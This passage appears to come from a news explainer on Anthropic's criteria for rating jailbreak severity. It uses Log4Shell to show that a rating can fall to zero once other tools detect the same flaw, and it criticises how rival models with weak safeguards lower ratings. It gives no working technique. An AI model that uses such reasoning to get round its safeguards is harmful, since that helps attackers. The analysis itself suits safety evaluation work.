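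The first criterion can also change, because it depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic's example, reported by IT Brief New Zealand, is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have been rated severe, but one that did so today would score zero because every scanner can detect the flaw.

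This rule keeps developers from treating common knowledge as a dangerous leak. But under it, a jailbreak is rated less serious whenever another company releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, even if both models would help the same attacker.
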